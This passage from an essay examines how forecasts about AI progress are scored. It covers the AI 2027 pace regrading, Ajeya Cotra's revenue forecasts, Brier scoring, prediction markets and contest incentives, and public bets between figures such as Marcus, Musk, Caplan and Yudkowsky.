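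The AI Futures Project took a different approach when it graded *AI 2027*. It compared the pace of progress in 2025 with the pace in its scenario and estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure it later revised to about 75%. If that pace had stayed constant, an event that the scenario placed 30 months after publication, in late 2027, would instead arrive after:

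30 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 46 months, or early 2029

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40 months, or mid-2028

This is more informative than marking the whole scenario right or wrong, but the result depends on which measures the team chose. The same scenario looks far worse in Naam's comparison with real research tasks, which uses a different measure.

Ajeya Cotra, whose median forecast of 2050 Yudkowsky attacked, reviewed her forecasts for 2025 on Planned Obsolescence and found errors in both directions. She had expected too much progress on nearly every benchmark. She had also expected leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue to reach about $17 billion in December, but it reached about $30.5 billion. A friend told her that the survey had probably understated the starting revenue. Revenue had grown almost sevenfold from the survey's figure of $4.5 billion but less than fivefold from the friend's figure of $6.4 billion,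 so the question writer might have been half to blame for her error.

For December 2026 she forecast $110 billion, with an 80% chance that it would be below $300 billion. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of the year. If that doesn't happen, nobody can fairly say that she promised it, but a columnist who had written "AI could automate its own research this year" would not have that protection.

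### How markets and tournaments reward forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 61 cents and a trader thinks the event is 80% likely, she can expect to make 19 cents on each one she buys. Buying raises the price until it reflects what traders collectively believe. A trader who thinks the event is less than 61% likely can profit by selling. Skeptics and enthusiasts lose money in the same way when they are wrong.

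Metaculus asks for probabilities and gives points instead of money. Sites like it need a scoring rule that makes honesty the best policy, and the Brier score is one. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, her expected score is:

p(q − 1)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

She can't change the second part, so she does best by reporting what she believes, which makes the first part zero. Exaggerating or understating by 20 points worsens her score by 0.04 on average.

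A prize for the single best forecaster destroys this incentive. Suppose 20 people enter a contest with one question and a $1,000 prize, and all of them think AI has a 30% chance of passing a test. If everyone says 30%, they share the prize and get $50 each. But anyone who says 0% instead will win the whole $1,000 if AI fails, which is worth $700 on average. The contest settles down only when 14 people say 0% and six say 100%:

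Those who say 0%: 0.7 × $1,000 ÷ 14 = $50 each

Those who say 100%: 0.3 × $1,000 ÷ 6 = $50 each

An honest forecaster now wins nothing, because someone else is always exactly right. Six of the 20 forecasters sound like wild optimists, and the other 14 sound like people who think progress has stopped. All of them are misreporting, but their average forecast is still 30%, so the crowd looks sensible. Contests with many questions, or with prizes in proportion to points, reduce the temptation to misreport.

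Markets also let traders gain standing before anyone knows the outcome. One of deBoer's readers bought contracts on a normal economy as soon as Manifold listed deBoer's conditions. The price rose, and the reader was soon in the running for promotion to the site's platinum league for correctly predicting what other traders would think, three years before the outcome would be known.

### Forecasts that escape scoring

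Sites such as Manifold and Metaculus can score predictions about whether unemployment will pass 18%, but not about whether language models will ever "really understand" anything. A forecaster who makes only the second kind of claim will never receive a score.

Famous people can also avoid betting. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, challenged Musk to a bet on the future of AI. Two years later, after Musk had made his forecast for the end of 2025, Marcus, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, offered him a bet that an investor had raised to $10 million. Musk took neither bet. Even $10 million would have been a weak incentive, since it is the same share of a $500 billion fortune as $2 is of $100,000.

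Distant deadlines discourage betting for a different reason. If money can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a contract that pays $1 in seven years is worth only 76 cents today, even to someone who is certain of winning:

$1 ÷ 1.04⁷ ≈ $0.76

The market could then show a probability of 76% for something that nobody doubts. When readers tried to turn Alexander's probabilities into bets, one said that a bet on a very distant year would be impractical. Caplan's second bet with Barnett, described in *Explosive Growth Bet*, runs to 2043 and addresses this problem by tying the stakes to an American share index. MacAskill and Moll set no money aside. Their agreement is "an honor commitment backed by reputation", so they are relying on the reputational penalty for not paying, which may be much harsher than the penalty for being wrong.

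People who expect AI to kill everyone couldn't collect if they won a bet on it. Usually, the doubter therefore pays first and gets back a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan has a bet of this type with Yudkowsky. The economist Scott Sumner commented that without the public debate it would be just a loan. Suppose the pessimist receives $100 now and must repay $200 in ten years, which is an interest rate of about 7% a year. If a bank would lend to him at 5%, he would do better to borrow there, since he won't have to repay the bank after the end of the world either. His willingness to pay extra shows that he wants to make a point, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks the disaster is.

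Whoever writes the question also decides which kind of progress counts. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That removed some of the tasks AI is worst at. deBoer chose economic statistics, which may barely change for years after AI can do a job. An optimist could lose deBoer's bet in the same year that a skeptic lost one about mathematics, and each could say that the other had picked the wrong test.

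Finally, an audience has to care about the score. Only 54 people had forecast the result of the Marcus–Brundage bet on Metaculus by January 2025, when Marcus's newsletter had 50,000 subscribers. The Guardian reported Caplan's surprise over GPT-4, but he had an unbroken betting record to lose. Newspapers are unlikely to report it when a forecaster's Brier score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20.
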